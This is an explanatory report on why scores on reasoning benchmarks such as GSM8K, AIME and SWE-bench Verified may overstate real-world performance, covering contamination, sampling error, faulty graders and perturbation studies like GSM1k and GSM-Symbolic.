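# Why reasoning benchmark performance may not predict performance on real-world tasks

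## What does a benchmark score claim, and what would it have to predict?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. Benchmarks also influence the direction of the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the "deep learning revolution" to 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals at classifying photographs in the ImageNet benchmark. The best-known benchmarks for language models have been collections of problems in arithmetic, competition mathematics, logic and programming, usually grouped together as "reasoning". Most people who read the scores want to know how a model will do on their own work, which seldom includes competition problems. It is far from obvious how well the scores predict this.

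A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by continuing the text, and it often does better if it writes out its working first. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when it had to answer straight away. But on harder mathematics, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that writing the steps first made their models less accurate. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, specifically to write out intermediate steps at length before they answer.

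### Four benchmarks

The arithmetic problems came from GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built by paying people to write about 8,500 word problems. Each takes two to eight steps and needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the split as 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Half of the six drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. How many sodas remain?

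A benchmark's scoring rule records whether an answer agrees with the key, and the key can be wrong. In one problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Tina has 36 sodas for a party and the guests drink 9, 8 and 5 of them, so 14 remain. The stored answer is 11, because the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number of sodas drunk. A grader using that key marks the correct answer wrong. A grader is whatever decides that an answer counts as correct, which here is a stored answer and elsewhere is a set of software tests or a human expert. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so this example is not typical.

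MATH, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Its grader also compares final answers with stored ones. Models from early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

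AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is an exam for students who did very well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises it, gives students three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA sets two versions a year, and AI evaluators combine them, so the UK government's *AIME 2026* test for models has 30 problems.

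SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 past issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 public software projects written in Python. The model works as an agent, acting over many steps with tools such as a code editor. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests that will grade its fix. Some of those tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it, while others passed both before and after and check that the agent's fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent's fix counts only if every test passes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half of the issues come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the issues in under an hour.

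Frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, have outgrown these tests. The top score on the AIME leaderboard run by Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, was 98.13% in April 2026, and the firm no longer runs the exam on new models. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and contamination (the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data).

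### What a score estimates

Suppose a model scores 90% on AIME 2026, which means it answered 27 of 30 questions correctly. The answers were already known, so the score is interesting only as an estimate of the model's average success, under one particular grader, on the distribution of tasks that those 30 questions sample.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this on a statistical footing. If the *n* questions are independent random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and the model gets a share *p* of them right, then the standard error of the score is

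√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

A score of 90% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends roughly 11 points either way. The same score on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K has a standard error of 0.8 points. These figures assume independent questions. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller found that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence. That calculation may also understate the standard error for a benchmark that takes nearly half of its tasks from one software project.

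*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two readings of a score separate names. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy, because the estimate of generalized accuracy also has uncertainty from the choice of questions.

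All this concerns random error, which a longer test reduces. A longer test does not ensure that the super-population is the one the reader cares about. GSM8K, for example, is not a random sample of the sums people need done. Its writers followed design rules, including one that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares the habit of reading such collections as measures of general ability to a children's story about a museum that claims to display everything in the world. The paper criticises the construct validity of these benchmarks, meaning the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

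An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds back results. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's published results on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one.

### Level, ranking and trend

A software team needs to know the model's level of performance, or how often it will succeed, to decide how much checking to budget for. A buyer choosing between two products needs only the ranking, or which model is better. Someone planning for the next few years cares most about the trend, or how fast models are improving. People use the same leaderboard to judge all three, but a score can predict one well and another poorly.

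A benchmark can overstate how accurate models will be on new data and still rank them in nearly the right order. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing image classifiers on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original photographs, far more than sampling error could explain. But the order of the models barely changed, and each point of improvement on the original photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, so the original test had, if anything, slightly understated progress.

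Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the useful part of a benchmark has always been its rankings, since absolute scores fail to replicate even between similar datasets. But he thinks rankings of language models are less reliable than those of ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers shared a training set, whereas language models learn from huge and differing scrapes of the internet, so a weaker model may rank higher only because more of its training data resembled the test.

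Model rankings can also depend on the kind of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MathArena, a platform that tests models on questions taken from recent research papers. On the September 2026 questions that call for a final answer, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.1%. On that month's formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line, Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%. But there were only 53 proof questions, so Opus led by six proofs. If the two scores are treated as independent, that lead is about 1.2 standard errors, too small to establish that the ranking really reverses.

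Trends have the worst record of the three. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from model size and estimated that scoring 80% on GSM8K would take a model with 10^16 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same method to estimate that scoring 40% on MATH would take 10^35 parameters. Nobody has built a model near the second size, yet AIME problems, which belong to the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, are now close to fully solved. Both forecasts were conditional on growth in size alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues said that real progress would probably need new algorithms. Progress did come from sources other than size, and the benchmark trend could not have been used to predict when.

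The trend in scores can also understate progress once a benchmark is nearly saturated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and attributes much of the remaining failure to the test itself. On MathArena's current questions, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate a score of 17.6% for the best model of May 2025 and 80.6% for the leader in autumn 2026. The two trends cover different subjects and periods, so they are not directly comparable, but a reader who had seen only the first might have concluded that progress was stalling.

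### Where the points go

When a model does worse at work than on the test, the drop can have several causes. To separate them, we can define five success rates for one model, changing one thing at each step. The values in the right-hand column are invented.

| Rate | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | The published score | 80% |
| A1 | Accuracy on new questions of the same kind | 74% |
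| A2 | Accuracy on changed or rarer versions of the questions | 66% |
| A3 | Success on those versions when the people who need the work judge it | 45% |
| A4 | Success in real working conditions | 50% |

Then

A0 − A4 = (A0 − A1) + (A1 − A2) + (A2 − A3) + (A3 − A4).

The middle rates cancel, so the identity holds whatever the numbers are. Recht and colleagues split the drop on ImageNet the same way, into parts due to tuning on the old test, a shift in the kind of image, and chance. With the invented values, the total loss of 30 points is 6 + 8 + 21 − 5. Most of the loss, 21 points, comes from replacing the automatic grader with human judges. Writing fresh test questions would address only the smallest of the three losses, 6 points.

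The last term is negative because this imaginary model does better in use than under test conditions. Its users might answer its questions or give it better tools. Any of the terms can be negative. The third is negative when a grader rejects good work, as happened on a large scale with the original SWE-bench. GPT-4o solved 16% of that benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a version from which OpenAI had removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Easier tasks account for some of that rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

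The size of each term depends on the order of the steps. Suppose human judges would accept 64% of the model's work on the new questions of the familiar kind, where the automatic grader passes 74%. Changing the grader first lowers the score by 10 points, and moving to rarer versions then lowers it by 19, from 64% to 45%. In the table's order, moving to rarer versions lowers the score by 21 points and changing the grader lowers it by 8. The total is 29 points either way, but the split differs because the gap between the judges and the grader is 10 points on familiar tasks and 8 on unusual ones. No order of subtraction can assign that interaction to one cause.

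So far this is about level. For ranking and trend, write G for a model's whole gap, A0 − A4, and compare two models X and Y:

A4(X) − A4(Y) = [A0(X) − A0(Y)] − [G(X) − G(Y)].

If two models both lose 30 points, the difference between them stays the same, even though each original score was 30 points too high. The ranking reverses only if the higher-scoring model's loss exceeds the other's by more than its original lead. The same reasoning applies to a trend if X is a newer model and Y an older one. ImageNet provides an example, with the new photographs in the place of A4. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model that Recht and colleagues tested fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Because the better model lost 1.8 points less, the improvement over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old photographs to 28.2 on the new ones.

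Hardly anyone has measured all five rates for one model on one family of tasks. The table can't be filled by adding terms from separate studies, such as a first term from a 2024 experiment on school arithmetic and a third from a review of code written by a 2026 agent. The identity works because the A1 that ends the first term is the same A1 that begins the second, measured for the same model on the same tasks, and separate studies share no such rate.

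## How much of a score comes from questions the model has already seen?

In principle, A0 − A1 is the easiest of the four losses to measure. Researchers write new questions of the same kind as the old ones and run the same model on both. But matching the two sets for difficulty is hard, and if the new questions are slightly harder, accuracy falls even for a model that was never trained on the old ones.

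Contamination is the best-known cause of a real gap. Developers train language models on text from the web, and most benchmarks are on the web too, often with their answers. AIME problems circulate online after each exam. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so the human fix for each bug is also public, as are release notes that describe it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers commonly delete training text that overlaps too much with a benchmark. This filter catches copies, but it can miss reworded questions, solutions posted without the question, and synthetic data (training problems written by another model) that closely imitates the test.

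### Inflation without a leak

A score can also be too high even if no test question was in the training data. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 questions, independently of the others. Single runs will average 90%, but the best of ten runs will average about 97%. If the developer publishes the best run, A0 − A1 is about 7 points, because the model still averages 90% on new questions. Real runs vary less, since a model solves some questions every time and others never, but publishing the best run always biases the score upward.

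Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found companies doing something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site let some companies test several private variants of a model and publish the result of only one. Meta had 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is within the noise, but a company that can discard the lower score can rank higher by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

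Several of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but that gives little reason to doubt the result for the identical copies. Although Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences rather than reasoning, the statistical effect is the same for any noisy score.

### GSM1k, a twin for GSM8K

To measure the gap on school arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write a new version of GSM8K in 2024, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a quality audit, the team also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 of the 2,108 problems became GSM1k.

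The GSM1k problems seem to be well matched to those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both.

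In 2024, models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse, and the Yi and Gemma families showed the same pattern more weakly. The frontier models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Even the models with large drops could solve arithmetic problems they had never seen. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

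Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and text from its training data tends to get a higher one. For each model they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test set,

(1/*C*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where each *x*ᵢ is a token (a word or part of a word) and *C* is the number of characters. Models that found the GSM8K text more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the link stronger, but on either reading much of the variation has some other source.

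The exceptions suggest what that source might be. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to build a reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution, and then trained Math-Shepherd with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on the correct lines of reasoning without the questions themselves. They also suspect that some developers chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. The Llemma models are exceptions in the other direction. They showed hardly any drop, although they assigned the test a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

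A little algebra helps to explain why the strongest models had the smallest drops. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test questions and solves the rest at its normal rate *a*. Then A0 = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, and A1 = *a*, so

A0 − A1 = *m*(1 − *a*).

Memorising 12% of the test adds 6 points to the score of a model that normally solves half the problems, but a model that normally solves 95% can gain at most 5 points, even by memorising the whole test. So the tiny drops of the 2024 frontier models are weak evidence that their training data were free of test questions. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the same view because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed the test questions from the training data of its largest model alone.

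### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. Developers soon began to report scores on it routinely when they announced new models. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests, which make scores too low, and contamination, which makes them too high.

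The evidence on faulty tests comes from an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one particular implementation. To pass a task from the code-checking project pylint, for example, an agent has to create a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work that the task description doesn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others.

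OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% share of faulty tasks cannot be assumed for the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Their faults are in the grader, and they would lower scores even if no model had ever seen the tasks.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and correctly suggested that Django had added it around version 4.1.

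OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the exact change that fixed it when given only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short piece of the issue's description. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

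These results show that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks or their fixes in training, but not how many points this added, and OpenAI gave no estimate. The only hint comes from the 31 near-impossible tasks. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them purely from memory, that added 6.2 points to its score. The true figure could be lower, because some may have been lucky guesses, or higher, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure in training, but the evidence is too weak to support this because it includes no comparison of scores with and without exposure.

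The two problems also make each other worse. An agent can solve a well-made task without having seen the original fix, but doing so is nearly impossible when the task depends on an unstated name. In the formula above, *a* is close to zero for such a task, so memorising it adds almost a full mark. Faulty tests therefore increase the score gained from contamination, especially near the top of the scale, where the sound tasks no longer separate the models.

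OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. Models questioned in the same way showed contamination there too, but less often, and none reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI, a research group, still describes how it runs the old benchmark on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which carries the label "Flawed".

### Questions from after the training date

Contamination is impossible if the answers did not exist when the developer trained the model. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al.) changes the names and numbers in old problems, but this doesn't rule out contamination because the method of solution stays the same. New competitions come closer to ruling it out. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. Because one year's exam can be harder than another's, it measured the models against each year's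 human contestants. Without contamination, a model should match about the same percentile of contestants in both years.

Many models did better than that on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points. The open-weight model QwQ-Preview-32B beat its expected score by about 40 points. The gaps were much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less famous contest, which fits the idea that fewer copies of its problems had reached the training data.

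The smaller AIME gaps could be due to chance. For a model that scores around 80%, a 10-point difference between two 30-question exams is about one standard error. Many models show gaps in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem because they all answered the same questions. A 40-point gap, however, is unlikely to be due to chance.

Even a new exam may contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, and one from HMMT 2025, were already online in a similar form. These were mostly easy problems and made little difference to the results. Exams also don't stay new for long. In June 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed MathArena scores on AIME 2026 of 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.2% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 came out after the exam, so its score doesn't prove that it can solve problems it has never seen.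 MathArena has since retired all its competition sets because of saturation and contamination.

Its replacement is a monthly set of questions from new research papers. Since August 2026 the questions have focused on open problems that the papers resolve. In the August set, 25 of the 57 final-answer questions ask for something an earlier paper had described as unknown. The models can run code but have no internet access. Dekoninck and colleagues report that scores on sets from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent". Leaked questions would raise scores on the older sets, which have had more time to enter the training data.

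The scores of five models on the three latest sets are:

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | Change, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% | −6.1 points |
| Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% | −6.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% | +0.5 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% | −19.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% | −5.6 points |

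Four of the five models scored lower in October than in August, but the question sets average only 52 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's score dropped by about 1.2 standard errors. Kimi K3.1 Pro's dropped by about 2, partly, perhaps, because the October questions were harder, as the other models' scores suggest. The table therefore doesn't show a leak, but a small one could have gone undetected.

Forecasting questions go further, because nobody knows the answers at the time of the test. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters predict the same events. One question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the professionals' average lead over a team of the ten best bots. The lead was 11.3 points per question in the third quarter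 of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20.0 in the second. By spring 2026 it was down to 1.25. In the summer it was 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935).

The near-tie holds only for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), from the group that runs that benchmark, reports a similar result, but the group last collected human forecasts in 2024.

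Neither forecasting result gives a value for A0 − A1, because there is no older, leaked version of the test to compare with. The bots' software may also have improved along with the models it uses. But memorised answers cannot explain the gain of almost 20 points in about a year, or a model's proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

### The size of the gap in late 2026

For a frontier model of late 2026 on mathematics, A0 − A1 is probably between zero and a few points. This estimate is inferred from MathArena's consistent scores, and a direct comparison like GSM1k would be better evidence. Because no score can exceed 100%, a model that solves 90.4% of new questions, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in October, can gain at most 9.6 points from having seen questions like them before. The invented 6-point loss in the table of five rates is therefore possible for such a model, but likely too high.

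The uncertainty is greater for public coding benchmarks, where the best clue is still the 6.2 points from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. It is also greater for weaker models, because their scores have more room to rise. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on MathArena, solved 45.7% of the October questions, so a leak could in theory add as much as 54 points to its score on a similar test. There is no evidence that this has happened. But on an old public benchmark, contamination could make a weaker model look almost as good as a frontier model while barely changing the frontier model's score.

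## What happens when only the names and numbers in a word problem change?

A model that does as well on new questions as on published ones can still fail because of details that shouldn't matter. Researchers test for this with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to benchmark problems. The mildest kind changes only the names and numbers in a word problem and keeps the solution method the same. If the score falls, part of the fall belongs to A1 − A2, the loss on altered questions. Another part may come from contamination, since new numbers make a memorised answer useless.

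### From questions to templates

The best-known experiment of this kind is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each one into a template. In one question, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys. The task is to find how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is 14. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and adds conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. A program then draws values that satisfy the conditions. One resulting version has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so the answer is 90.

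The team used a program to check that the original values produced the original answer and that none of those values remained in the template's text. They also read ten versions of each question by hand, and later reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They made 50 versions of each of the 100 templates and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 tests, each containing one version of every template.

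The tests covered 21 small and medium open-weight models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four OpenAI models. Every prompt began with eight worked examples. All the models except OpenAI's o1 models always chose the most likely next token, so each would give the same answer every time it got the same question.

Each model's scores varied across the 50 tests. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was on the high side of the scores on the variants. Gemma2-9B solved 87.0% of the originals and an average of 79.1% of the variants. Phi-3.5-mini went from 88.0% to 82.1%, and GPT-4o from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had little effect on the average, changing only the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it most.

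Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models match questions to solution steps from their training data. A reader who wants to predict performance mainly needs to know how misleading the score on the original questions was, which depends on how much of the spread and how much of the drop were due to chance.

### The spread that chance produces

If a model answers each question correctly with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its scores should equal the standard error from Miller's formula. For Phi-3.5-mini, with *p* = 0.821 and 100 questions, that is 3.8 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses this binomial model to argue that the spread of scores in GSM-Symbolic is unsurprising. GPT-4o's 50 scores run from about 91% to 98%, all within the 95% confidence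 interval around its score on the original questions.

A 15-point gap between the best and worst of 50 tests is consistent with a standard deviation of 3.8. In 50 draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average. That gives an expected gap of 17 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 18 for Gemma2-9B, so both models varied less than independent coin flips would.

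The scores varied less than a binomial distribution predicts because some questions are easier than others. If the model solves versions of template *t* with probability *p*ₜ, the variance of the number of correct answers is Σ *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ). This is never more than *N* *p*(1 − *p*), the binomial variance for *N* equally hard questions, where *p* is the average of the *p*ₜ. For example, a model that always solves 80 of 100 templates and never solves the other 20 will score exactly 80% on all 50 tests.

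In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a true reasoner should behave as in this extreme case. Someone who understands a school arithmetic question will also solve it with the names changed, so they see almost any spread as a sign of fragility. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

If a model solves a given template only some of the time, binomial variance explains the size of the spread in its scores, but not why the model is inconsistent. Arithmetic slips are one reason, though they can't easily explain why results change when only the names are different.

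The inconsistency between versions of the same problem is also large. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models and counted the templates on which each was consistent, meaning always right or always wrong. The largest model, Gemma 2 27B, was consistent on 56 of 100 templates, Phi-3.5-mini on 33 and Gemma 7B on only 10. One correct answer from a model like these is poor evidence that it will solve the same problem with new figures.

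### Is the average drop real?

The score on the original questions comes from a single test of 100 questions, so for a model that solves about 85% of them, the score has a standard error of 3.6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated this score as exact when they compared it with the 50 variant scores, and so found a significant difference for most models. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for error in both the original and variant scores. They found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral-7B-Instruct) and one did significantly better (Llama3-8B). For the other 21, the difference could be chance.

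Two of those four results are probably mistakes in the data. In five cases, GSM-Symbolic's results table gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on the variants. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version both have 25.6%, although one had solved 50% of the originals and the other 33%. When Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma-7B, it solved 47.7% of the variants, about the same share as of the originals. Llama3-8B solved 47.4%, compared with 74.6% in the earlier table, and its apparent gain became a loss of 7.6 points. Most likely, somebody copied figures from one row to another, although differences in model versions and prompts may also have contributed.

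A real drop can still give a non-significant result. With only 100 original questions, Ivanova and colleagues' test can detect a difference of about 7 points for a model near 85% and about 10 points for a model near 50%. It would usually miss a real drop of 5 points.

Testing many models together gives more statistical power, but related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Ivanova and colleagues therefore took one model from each of seven families and tested whether the seven differences tended to go in the same direction. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model in each family and 0.078 with the smallest. This is weak evidence for a drop, but with only seven models the p-value cannot go below 0.016, even if all seven do worse, as they did on GSM-NoOp, a version with an irrelevant clause in each question.

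### Larger numbers and compounding errors

Scores could also drop without any memorisation if the variants are harder than the originals. The toy problem's variants clearly are, because they use larger numbers. The original total was 62 and the answer was 14, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and allows answers from 85 to 200. On the version with 238 toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 and answered that the problem contained an error.

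To estimate the effect of larger numbers, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in plain addition as the numbers get longer. The toy problem takes three operations. With numbers from the template's ranges, the estimated chance of getting all three right is

0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 = 0.82.

With smaller ranges, closer to the original values, the product is 0.955 × 0.954 × 0.950 = 0.87. So a model that understood the problem perfectly would still lose 4.5 points to arithmetic. Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.9 points over the whole benchmark. Llama3-8B-Instruct, which is better at addition, would lose only 0.8 points from the same change. However, these estimates come from one template, and the ranges in the other 99 may be closer to the original values.

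The same calculation applies to any task with several steps. If a solution has *k* steps, and each is correct with probability *p* independently of the rest, then the probability that all of them are correct is *p*ᵏ. Small differences in *p* become large ones when *k* is high:

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 8 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 61% |
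| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 95% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right will solve about 92% of the longest GSM8K problems, which take eight steps. If larger numbers reduce its accuracy per step to 98%, it will solve about 85%, so a one-point drop per step lowers overall accuracy by seven points. These estimates are too low for a model that corrects its mistakes or whose errors cluster in the same few problems.

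Arithmetic errors explain only some of the drop, at least on the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the variants. By the *p*ᵏ rule, that difference lowers accuracy by about 2 points on a four-step problem and 4 points on an eight-step one. The reported drop for this model was 7.9 points. In the later run it was 3.4 points, and arithmetic errors could account for most of that.

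### Running the models again

Długosz and colleagues also used a better statistical method. The test that Ivanova and colleagues applied treats the originals and the variants as unrelated samples, so differences in difficulty between templates count as noise. Długosz and colleagues instead fitted, for each model,

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *a*ₜ + *bV*.

Here *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *a*ₜ measures how easy template *t* is for the model, and *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. A negative *b* means the model does worse on variants than on originals from the same templates. To estimate the uncertainty in *b*, they repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

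In this run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was significant at the 5% level for eight models, but 20 tests at that level would produce about one false positive by chance. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

As with the AIME gaps, the agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same originals, which may be slightly easier than the variants. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues added the size of each question's numbers (roughly the total count of digits) to their formula, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

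Some of those four drops remained after the adjustment. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.33 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.59 times after it, so larger numbers seem to explain much of its drop. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, the odds ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.58, and its drop stopped being significant mainly because it was already close to the threshold.

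One experiment gives better evidence about arithmetic because the models wrote a short Python program for each problem and the computer did the sums. With the more detailed of two prompts, Phi-2 solved 66.0% of the originals and 63.8% of the variants, so its loss shrank from 20 points to 2. None of the eight models dropped significantly in this format. A weak model that can run code should therefore lose much less when the numbers change than GSM-Symbolic suggests.

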